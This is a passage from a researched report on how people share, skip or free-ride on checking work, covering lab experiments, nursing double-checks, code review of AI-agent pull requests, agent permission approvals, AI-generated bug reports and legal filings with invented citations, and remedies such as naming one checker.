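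People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Having a partner accounted for about 13% of the variation between people. Partners couldn't copy each other, because a partition hid their screens and the researchers had told them not to talk. People with a partner checked less because they knew someone else had the same job, which free-riding predicts and social proof can't explain.

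Together, two partners covered 125 reports, 13 more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. That goes further than their data, because so small a study could easily miss a real difference of 13 reports. Still, the pairs covered fewer than the roughly 137 reports expected if two people had worked independently and each checked as often as those working alone.

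The averages also reveal how the pairs' checks overlapped. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

| | One person alone | Pairs in the experiment | Pairs taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that nobody checked | 32 | 19 | 0 |
| Reports that one person checked | 112 | 81 | 144 |
| Reports that both people checked | – | 44 | 0 |
| Checks per person | 112 | 85 | 72 |

The pairs made more than enough checks to cover every report, but many were duplicates of the partner's checks. If partners had taken turns, each would have made 13 fewer checks and the pair would have missed nothing. The volunteer's dilemma involves the same kind of poor coordination. In that game's mixed equilibrium, a pair is worse protected than one person, but these pairs were not worse protected than people working alone, perhaps partly because people working alone skipped 22% of the reports. In the simplest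 version of the model, a person working alone skips none.

It is harder to say whether anyone checked too little. The automated system made no mistakes during the experiment, so no check found one. Every check also took time away from the other two tasks, and Cymek and colleagues don't report how well participants did on them. Someone who left some of the monitoring to a partner may have ordered the supplies more accurately.

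Cymek and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013), in which people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss failures. Neither experiment compared the pairs' combined results with one person's. People working alone had checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reports two experiments in which the system did fail. Participants who expected the researchers to evaluate only their pair's joint result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

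Even if each person finds 25% fewer failures when working with a partner, a pair usually still finds more than one person alone. If a person alone finds 80% of failures and each partner finds 60%, two partners who miss failures independently find 84% between them. The pair loses this advantage only if the person alone finds at least 89%, or if partners tend to miss the same failures. Otherwise the pairs probably had a small advantage that the experiments couldn't detect.

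Expecting feedback reduced loafing, even though the system and the partner stayed the same and only what a missed failure would mean for the person who missed it changed. So the participants who loafed could probably have checked more, but lacked a reason to.

### Checking after a robot

People who use AI usually check a finished output rather than monitor a system alongside a colleague. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) used a task closer to that kind of checking. In the experiment, 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except inside a small window that the students moved across it, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long.

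One group worked alone. The other received pictures on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, but the researchers had prepared the marks and the robot had inspected nothing. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. But people working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

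The effect was moderate (*r* = 0.29), but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which considers only whether people do worse when they inspect after a robot. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The researchers suspect that participants kept moving the window out of routine while paying less attention to what it showed. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people opened the information that revealed an error but still missed it. If this is common, counting clicks or minutes makes checking look more thorough than it is.

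The experiment can't separate free-riding on the robot from two other explanations. Before the robot missed anything, participants had seen it mark 72 defects without a mistake. Their attention may have drifted, as it does with any reliable machine (automation complacency). They may also have reasonably concluded that there was little left to find.

People working alone found about 80% of all the defects. The robot marked 95%, and its human partners found two thirds of the rest, so together they found about 98%, provided the humans left the correct marks in place. The robot's help far outweighed the reduction in human attention. But an employer who had tested these inspectors alone would have expected them to catch 85% of the defects the robot missed, rather than the 66% they did catch.

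When the first checker is a person, the second may also check less often. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. Checking less can be a reasonable decision, since a check is worth less when fewer errors remain.

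### Fact-checking in company

People may check less even when they have no partner and merely believe that others are present. *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) reports eight experiments on this. In one, participants read 36 news headlines and marked each as true or false, or flagged it for fact-checking. Half saw only their own username at the side of the screen. The rest also saw the names of 102 other people who had supposedly logged on. According to Columbia Business School, where the researchers worked, people who thought they were in a group flagged 35% fewer statements on average across the experiments.

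Jun and colleagues considered three explanations. People might leave the checking to others, follow a social norm of taking others at their word, or feel safe and less vigilant in a crowd. The researchers favour the last explanation, and Johar compares it to animals that feel safer in a herd.

Some of the evidence does count against free-riding. Information Today's *Fact checking and group think* reports that the pattern stayed the same whether participants gained or lost points for flagging, or earned points for performance. Someone who gains points for their own flags has no reason to leave the flagging to others. In another test, exercises that put people on their guard nearly doubled the number of statements they flagged in a group. This also fits the vigilance explanation, but it is weaker evidence because such exercises might increase checking regardless of why it had fallen.

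If Jun and colleagues are right, the presence of other people can reduce checking without either of the two forces discussed so far. People don't have to expect others to check, or see others not checking. Telling them that nobody else has checked would then increase checking less than it does among free-riders, because they weren't relying on anyone else to check.

In these experiments, however, flagging a statement only marked it for checking later, so the results are more about deciding to check than about actually checking. They also don't show how many flags would have been best. People in groups may have flagged too few statements, or people working alone may have flagged too many.

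### Two nurses and one dose

Shared checking has long been part of nursing. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) notes that double-checks are widespread in cancer care although little evidence supports them.

A more recent trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), studied 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs in 41 simulated two-hour sessions. The researchers planted errors in the medicines. In random order, each pair gave some sets of medicines after one nurse had checked them and others after both nurses had checked them separately.

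| Nurses | Errors found by a single check | Errors found by a double check | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 |

The adjusted ratio compares double with single checks after allowing for other factors, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two percentages. For the less experienced nurses, it does not differ significantly from 1.

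Overall, two nurses caught about 11 more of every hundred errors than one nurse did, and took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm those additional errors would have done, which a simulation can't measure.

The gain was also smaller than two independent checks would give. If each nurse found 66.3% of errors independently of the other, two would together find 88.6%. Part of the shortfall probably comes from errors that are hard for everyone to notice. Another part seems to come from loafing, since the less experienced nurses detected errors at a 26% higher rate when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Like the analyst who leaves the checking to a manager, they seem to have relied on the second checker, although some may have hurried because a colleague was waiting.

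Reviewers disagree about the earlier research. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarises Koyama and colleagues' review of 13 studies. It counts three as high quality, only one of which showed fewer medication errors with double-checking. No study found a difference in harm to patients. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* objects that one of the three measured only whether staff followed the rule, and that the other two favoured double-checking.

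One of those two was observational, so something other than the double-check may explain its lower error rate. The other, described in AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), was a randomised trial in a simulated emergency. According to PSQH, two people were better than one at noticing a wrong vial and, by a smaller margin, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Both sides can be right if double-checks help people detect errors but nobody has yet shown that they prevent harm.

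How a double-check is done matters as much as whether it is done. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check, none of which they caught. In 14 cases, they checked the step that contained the error but missed it, much as the people in the circuit-board experiment looked at defects without seeing them. In the other 15, the double-check apparently didn't include that step.

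Telling checkers exactly what to verify can help them find many more errors. *Independent double checks*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, cites a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. The second nurses found 80% of these errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it did not. By comparison, the whole benefit of a second nurse in the 2026 trial was 11 percentage points.

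Nurses on real wards sometimes skip double-checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the reasons, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also warns that a record of a double-check doesn't prove that two people checked independently, because one nurse may have told the other what to expect.

A trial in working emergency departments had more encouraging results. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarises the trial, in which emergency physicians systematically checked one another's cases. This significantly reduced adverse events, which in this trial included near misses. Most of the reduction was in near misses, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the overall reduction suggests. The trial compared organised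 checking by two physicians with the usual routine, so it did not test free-riding.

### Naming one code reviewer

The largest experiment on shared checking took place at Meta, which owns Facebook. Programmers there can send a code change to a whole team for review, and each member may then assume that someone else will deal with it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) tested the effect of having software also assign one person to the review. The researchers randomly divided 12,500 programmers who submitted code changes into two equal groups. For one group, changes addressed to a team went only to the team, as before. For the other, the software also assigned one reviewer, picked at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable.

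Naming a reviewer reduced the time that changes spent waiting for review or under review by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before. One programmer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer.

The researchers attribute the improvement to a weaker *bystander effect*, the tendency of each person to do less when a group shares responsibility. That is plausible, but the software both named a specific reviewer and mostly picked people who review often and know the author's earlier work. Even if everyone on a team is willing to do a review, the team may be slow because its members don't know which of them should do it. Assigning a random team member would have separated the effect of naming someone from the effect of choosing someone suitable.

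The experiment also measured delay, not errors. Unlike an output in the simplest volunteer's dilemma, a code change waiting for review is visible to the whole team, so free-riding can delay the check rather than prevent it.

Meta's researchers sensibly tracked viewing time to make sure that reviewers weren't approving changes without reading them. But time spent doesn't guarantee a good review, since in the robot experiment the people who worked after the robot spent as long as those who worked alone and found fewer defects. Meta's experiment is therefore good evidence that naming someone gets a review done sooner, but little evidence about whether the review is any better.

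### When the person being checked can respond

In the experiments so far, nobody could take advantage of a lack of checking, because the circuit boards had the same defects whoever looked at them. These experiments therefore can't test the paradox of penalties, in which harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections but no less cheating. A test would need one player who can cheat and another who decides whether to inspect.

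The test would have to measure cheating precisely, because a modest departure from the theory would reverse the theory's practical conclusion. In the earlier example, harsher punishment halved the audits and left the share of bad answers at 10%, so slightly more bad answers got through. If it also cut that share below about 8.6%, fewer would get through than before.

The experiment would also need many rounds. Agarwal and colleagues note that players who adjust their behaviour gradually don't generally converge to the mixed equilibrium, so a short session might fall within a period of unusually heavy or light checking.

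### Short sessions and lasting habits

Most of these experiments assigned people at random, so they show that a partner, a crowd or a named reviewer caused the difference in behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how people behave after months of working together.

An equilibrium requires each person to know roughly how often the others check. Partners in the simulated control room couldn't learn this, because they couldn't see each other's checks and no failure ever revealed that both had skipped one, so they acted on what they already believed about partners. Colleagues who share work for a year find out who is careful. They may start taking turns, which would make them more reliable than the pairs in the laboratory, or they may discover that nothing happens when they stop checking.

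The trends within a session were mixed. In the control room, people working alone checked slightly more as time went on, and people with a partner slightly less. Pairs clearly outperformed individuals for about the first eight minutes, then lost most of their advantage. In the circuit-board experiment, both groups sped up equally over about 90 minutes. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch expects larger losses of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. People may also loaf less than usual when they know researchers are watching them.

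The monitoring and nursing experiments used pairs, and the crowd in the fact-checking experiments was only a list of names, so these experiments don't test the prediction that ten people sharing an output are less safe than two.

None of these experiments asked several people to check the same text or code from a generative AI system, and most were done before such systems were widely used at work. A false claim in a fluent report may be harder to notice than a scratch on a circuit board, and the report's readers may not know who else has received it. People probably free-ride on one another's checks of AI output too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

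The experiments also provide much more evidence about free-riding than about social proof. None of them had participants watch a colleague use something without checking it. A direct test could give people the same AI-written report and tell some of them, at random, that a colleague had already used it unchecked. Free-riders would then check more, and people who follow the norm would check less. The researchers would also need to ask participants what they thought the colleague had done, since anyone who already assumed that nobody had checked would learn nothing.

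## What records and surveys of real work show

Records of real work cover much longer periods than the experiments, but they usually show only that someone left a comment or pressed a button. They rarely show how carefully anyone read, and almost never how many errors got through.

### Who reviews code written by AI agents

The most detailed records come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Someone proposes a change to a project by submitting a *pull request*, which others can read, discuss and approve. A maintainer then merges it into the project or rejects it. AI coding agents can write a whole pull request themselves, and GitHub keeps a public history of each one.

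Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of these, 61% received no review, 23% were reviewed only by AI systems, and people took part in reviewing the other 16%.

But people's code often goes without human review too. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. In the other projects, the figure for agents was about 10%. Much of the lack of human review therefore seems to come from the kind of project that uses agents, perhaps one with a single active developer, rather than from reviewers treating AI code less carefully.

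These records can understate checking, because a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no record of having read it. They can also overstate checking, because some comments are instructions to an AI system, for example to fix a failing test, which someone can give without having read the code. Such instructions made up about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

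Human review of agents' code has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed GitHub projects that use agents. In mid-2025, over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. The share of projects that merged all their agents' pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% to 13%.

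If agents were improving during these months, a reviewer following the rule for one person would have had less reason to check each change. Perhaps people gave agents more important work, or projects that had first let agents' changes through as an experiment began to treat them like any others, but the records don't show which.

The records do show who took part. The table gives the average across projects for merged pull requests over the whole period. It weights every project equally and includes the early months, so the first row is higher than the February 2026 figures.

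| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, the person in the second row is usually the one who told the agent what to write. If that person counts as the author and the agent as a tool, someone other than the author reviewed 25% of agents' pull requests and 48% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, the person who instructed it is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents rises to 66%. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Someone who asked for a change knows what it was supposed to do, which helps in checking it. But if they misunderstood something when they gave the instructions, the agent's code and their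 review may both contain the same mistake.

Reviewers also checked some kinds of change more than others. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's code, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. Reviewers seem to have been following the private rule, since an error in a test usually does less immediate damage than one in a bug fix. Skipping review of tests may still be a mistake, because a bad test can let later errors through.

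In contrast, *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, in one group of contributors without special privileges, outsiders reviewed 82.7% of people's pull requests but only 63.6% of agents'. After allowing for the size of the change, whether it included tests and how popular the project was, the odds of human review were 64% lower for agents' pull requests. So whether agents' code gets less review than people's depends on the projects and contributors compared. None of these datasets records whether a maintainer skipped a review because a colleague might do it, so they can't show free-riding.

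### How long agents' code waits and how often people accept it

Projects merge agents' code faster than people's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues report that the median time to merge agents' code rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for people's code rose from about five hours to eight. An analysis of 8.1 million pull requests by LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, seems to contradict this. According to the blog TechTrenches, which cites the analysis, a quarter of the agent-written pull requests waited at least 17.6 hours before anyone picked them up, compared with 3.4 hours for those written without AI.

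Both can be right, because time to merge covers only the pull requests that were merged. In LinearB's data, teams merged 33% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84% of manual ones. People may quickly merge the agent work they asked for and leave the rest in the queue. A long wait also doesn't mean that anyone eventually reads the code carefully.

Other datasets give higher acceptance rates. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent-written pull requests that popular projects had already decided on. Maintainers merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed the setup of servers, networks and access rights. Maintainers were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge an agent's pull request than a person's for the same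 type of change in the same project.

Maintainers were therefore not simply approving AI code without scrutiny, and they may even have been too strict with it. In 2,645 matched pairs, agents and people introduced potentially wasteful settings, such as oversized servers, at almost the same rate (10.4% and 10.3%). But this comparison covers only one kind of fault, and the agents' changes may have had others.

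Barrak and colleagues also found pull requests that people had submitted under their own names but whose history showed that an agent had helped write them. For most types of change, maintainers accepted these about as often as people's own work. The submitters may have checked the code first, or the maintainers may have trusted a familiar name. If the maintainers relied on the name, they and the submitters could each be leaving the check to the other, as the analyst and the manager did. After the researchers excluded openly declared agents and routine bots, these hidden cases made up 12% of the remaining pull requests, so studies that miss them count some AI-assisted code as human work.

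A small comparison in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows how much depends on who is allowed to merge. It covers pull requests meant to make software faster in five projects, where one agent, Devin, did almost all of the agents' work.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone else approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged after approval | 95% | 96% |
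| Merged without approval | 12% | 61% |

In the projects studied, about 8% of agents' pull requests and 29% of people's were merged without anyone else's approval. In most of the human cases, the author merged their own work. An agent usually can't do that, so someone else has to decide to merge its code.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from about one per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

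Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. The pull requests hadn't got smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier to review. Approvals of people's code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved.

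The evidence doesn't rule out that the agents improved. Better agents would have raised approvals of their own code without affecting approvals of people's code. They would also have given reviewers less to comment on, even if the reviewers read just as carefully. Each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of better agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

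Counting how many approved pull requests turn out to be faulty could show why a reviewer has started approving more of them. Suppose a reviewer first approves 30 of every 100 pull requests, three of which turn out to be faulty, and later approves 37. If three of the 37 are faulty, the reviewer has become more efficient, but if eight are, the reviewer has become careless or overworked.

Some evidence points to overwork. The median delay between an agent's submission and a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. Overwork could explain the pattern without free-riding or copying, because one person facing a long queue of mostly acceptable code has reason to read faster. The trend may also fit the growth in human review after mid-2025, if people reviewed a larger share of agents' pull requests but spent less effort on each.

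### How people supervise an agent while it works

Programmers can also check an agent before it finishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked permission before each action, such as running a command, unless the user turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

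Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's instructions), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the two figures aren't independent. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse at the next prompt, while users without prompts can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Some interruptions also weren't checks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing information or correct it, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start.

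Less supervision can still be enough. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Lighter supervision of harder tasks is more worrying. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The worker in Huang and colleagues' model also left the hardest tasks unchecked, but did so because redoing them was so laborious.

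Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They evidently still read some of what the agent showed them, though they may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted something different rather than because the plan contained an error.

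Approving nearly every request can be sensible. Suppose reading a request properly takes a programmer five seconds, worth about 10 cents, and one request in 10,000 would do damage. If the damage would cost the programmer $500, reading saves the programmer an expected 5 cents, so approving without reading is the better choice for them. If the same damage would cost the programmer's company $5,000 in total, reading saves the company an expected 50 cents, so the programmer would be checking too little from the company's point of view, even without free-riding.

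A test with 1,053 paid participants suggests that people miss real dangers too. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may be more careful, because the participants worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which gave it a reason to present manual approval as ineffective. That check became the default on many plans in August 2026, so an action that the user didn't approve may still have been checked.

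### When the recipient has to do the checking

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting most new reports to a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027 (ITPro, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, 2026). Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of imaginary bugs and of real ones that hardly mattered (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, 2026). The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had already ended their own reward programme for the same reason. They once received seven AI-generated reports in 16 hours.

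Each sender can rationally submit reports without checking them. Suppose an AI-generated report costs $1 to produce, and one in 50 describes a real bug and earns $500. Fifty reports cost the sender $50 and bring in $500. Checking them all first, at $40 each, would cost another $2,000 and bring in nothing more, because Google checks every report before it pays. If Google spends $100 checking each report, it spends $5,000 to find one real bug. If the sender had checked them first, the two together would have spent $2,100 on checking, including $100 for Google to confirm the real bug.

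Sending Google unchecked AI-generated bug reports looks like free-riding, because the sender can skip the check and still benefit from Google's. Some senders may also be unable to tell a real bug from an invented one. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where sometimes nobody checks, Google's staff did check the reports, and the harm came from the time it took. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, describes reviewers as overwhelmed.

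The pause ends that burden but also turns away people who would have checked their reports. Google still accepts some reports through its other programmes, so not all of their findings are lost. AI can be good at finding bugs, and it has helped Google's own teams find flaws that people had missed for years. The problem is that anyone can now send a convincing report without knowing whether it is true.

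### Documented failures and who caught them

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed several authorities and cited a case that didn't exist, as Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors.

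The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces much of the letter in which Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, apologised to the judge. According to the letter, whoever prepared the motion didn't follow the firm's rules on AI, which required lawyers to verify anything it produced, and the firm's ordinary review of citations then missed the errors. So at least one check probably took place and didn't work. Nobody has said publicly whether the people involved were relying on one another, although an emergency motion leaves little time for checking.

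Boies Schiller had a strong reason to check the other side's motion closely, because mistakes in it could help its own client. The journalist David Lat, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the firm had earlier missed AI errors in a filing by lawyers on its own side in another case. This fits the idea that lawyers trust allies, but not opponents, to have checked their own filings, though two cases can't establish it.

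Three lawyers in a Delaware case could have checked a brief that cited invented authorities, but the court found the errors instead. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the magistrate judge held that all three had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, accepted responsibility for the errors but said he had received the brief at the last minute. His account suggests time pressure, but it doesn't show whether the other two had expected him to check the brief.

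Deloitte's report for an Australian government department had passed through both organisations before Chris Rudge noticed an invented book in it. According to an article in the Observer, the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department had paid for expert work and may reasonably have assumed that the experts had checked it, though no public evidence shows whether it made that assumption.

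| Document | Who could have checked first | Who found the errors | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California brief | Lawyers at two firms | The special master | The second firm didn't ask where the research came from |
| Deloitte report | Consultants and civil servants | An outside academic | Nothing |
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | The lawyers who prepared it and those who reviewed its citations | The opposing firm | Someone broke the rules on AI, and the review missed the errors |
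| Delaware brief | Three lawyers | The court | One lawyer received the brief at the last minute |

In all four cases, somebody outside the group that produced the document found the errors. That doesn't show that checks inside such groups are useless, because the public doesn't hear about the errors that colleagues catch. Suppose a thousand documents each contain an error, and three colleagues check each document, each with an independent 80% chance of finding it. On average, they find 992 of the errors. If the other eight become public, every public case is one in which all three colleagues missed the error.

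The sample is also biased because invented citations are easier to expose than bad assumptions, and because courts and opposing lawyers read briefs far more closely than most people read office memos. A growing number of cases with invented citations could mean that lawyers check less, that more of them use AI, or that courts have got better at spotting the errors. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many lawyers used AI and filed a correct brief.

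Somebody has to pay for the work of finding such errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. Those lawyers had first tried to collect the money directly but got only evasive responses.

Some failures have led people to check more. In September 2023, the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. He had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the AI had misread a word. An article in Social Europe, by a writer who works with Norwegian newspapers, says that editors at those papers now read every summary before publication. The writer warns that an editor who finds nothing wrong for a month may keep reading but stop noticing errors, much as people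 did after watching a robot mark 72 defects correctly.

### What workers and managers report

Surveys can cover ordinary work that never reaches a court or a newspaper. Several have included questions about *workslop*, the name researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab gave to AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. TechTrenches summarises their findings and those of a survey by Glean, a software vendor.

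| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BetterUp Labs and Stanford, September 2025 | 1,150 US desk workers | 40% had received workslop in the past month |
| A later paper by the same team | 962 full-time desk workers | About 53% had sent AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality |
| Glean, 2026 | 6,000 workers | 41% sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked |

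None of these questions measures checking directly. A worker might read a poor report carefully and send it anyway because it is due in an hour, or verify code by running it without being able to explain it. The true share could also be higher than 53%, because people may not admit to sending bad work or may not recognise it as bad. BetterUp, which sells coaching, paid for the second survey, and Glean also has a commercial interest in how companies use AI.

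Survey respondents who received workslop estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece. If a sender could prevent that with a 15-minute check, checking every output would save time overall whenever more than about one in eight was workslop. But a sender who skips the check still saves 15 minutes, because the recipient is the one who spends two hours dealing with any workslop.

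However, senders can damage their own reputations. In the first survey, 42% of recipients said they now found the sender less trustworthy, and 32% were less willing to work with that person again. Someone who depends on the same colleagues for years therefore has more reason to check AI output than someone who sends Google a bug report and never deals with its reviewers again.

People were more likely to report sending poor AI work if their employers encouraged AI use. Social proof could explain this, if encouragement makes unchecked use seem normal. But these employers may also reward speed, or their staff may simply use AI more often and so have more chances to send something bad. Researchers might be able to separate these explanations by also asking people what they had seen their colleagues do.

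Some workers may lack the knowledge to check AI output. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, 58 described obstacles to inspecting AI responses, including not knowing the subject well enough. Checking takes people without that knowledge more effort and finds fewer errors, so weighing their own effort against their own benefit could be enough to explain why they skip it.

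According to Social Europe, a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in spring 2026 found that 57% of managers had fixed or redone work in which a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. The article doesn't name the pollster or give the wording of the question. The figure includes managers who did this only once, so it doesn't show how common such work is. Managers also redid colleagues' work before AI.

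In the same poll, 77% of respondents said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. That fits the growth in human review on GitHub, but people tend to describe themselves as careful, and they can take extra care only when they know that AI was involved. Even extra care may not be enough, since AI-assisted work may contain more errors or errors that are harder to see.

Some of this checking falls on specialists. The vendor Knit surveyed 154 Americans who do research for companies, for example on customers or markets. According to the Observer, 90% said they spent about seven hours a week fixing AI outputs before senior leaders saw them. If that is accurate, these companies catch many errors that will never appear in a list of failures. But 92% said that people outside the research team were producing AI-based findings and acting on them with no oversight of their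 methods. The respondents have an interest in saying so, because it makes their jobs look more necessary.

Smaller firms often have no procedure for checking AI output. In a 2026 Nationwide survey of small and mid-sized business owners, which the Observer also cites, 36% had a written AI policy and 25% had a procedure for verifying AI-generated information before using it in business decisions. Written procedures are an imperfect measure of checking, since an owner who makes every decision alone may not need one, and Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers didn't follow the one their firm had.

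## Remedies and how well each is supported

A remedy has to address why people skip checks. A written procedure doesn't change what they gain or lose by checking, so they may ignore it for the same reasons they skipped checks before.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Best support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one checker, or requiring two | Free-riding | Experiments with people |
| Random audits and planted errors | Errors too rare to make checking worthwhile | Theorems |
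| Paying checkers by comparing their reports | Nobody can tell who really checked | Theorems |
| Liability, and safety rules for AI firms | Harm that falls on others | Economic models |
| Outside auditors | Users who can't test an AI system themselves | Arguments from the history of finance |
| Cheaper or more visible checks | Laborious checks, or unchecked use that looks normal | Simulations, and machine-checked proofs for some outputs |

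### One named checker or two

If a manager names one person to check an output, that person knows that nobody else will. The best evidence for this remedy is Meta's experiment, which found faster code reviews but didn't measure errors.

Naming one person to check AI outputs doesn't change what that person stands to lose from errors, so it does little if errors mostly hurt other people. The group also comes to depend on that person's skill, and colleagues who might have noticed an error in passing may stop looking.

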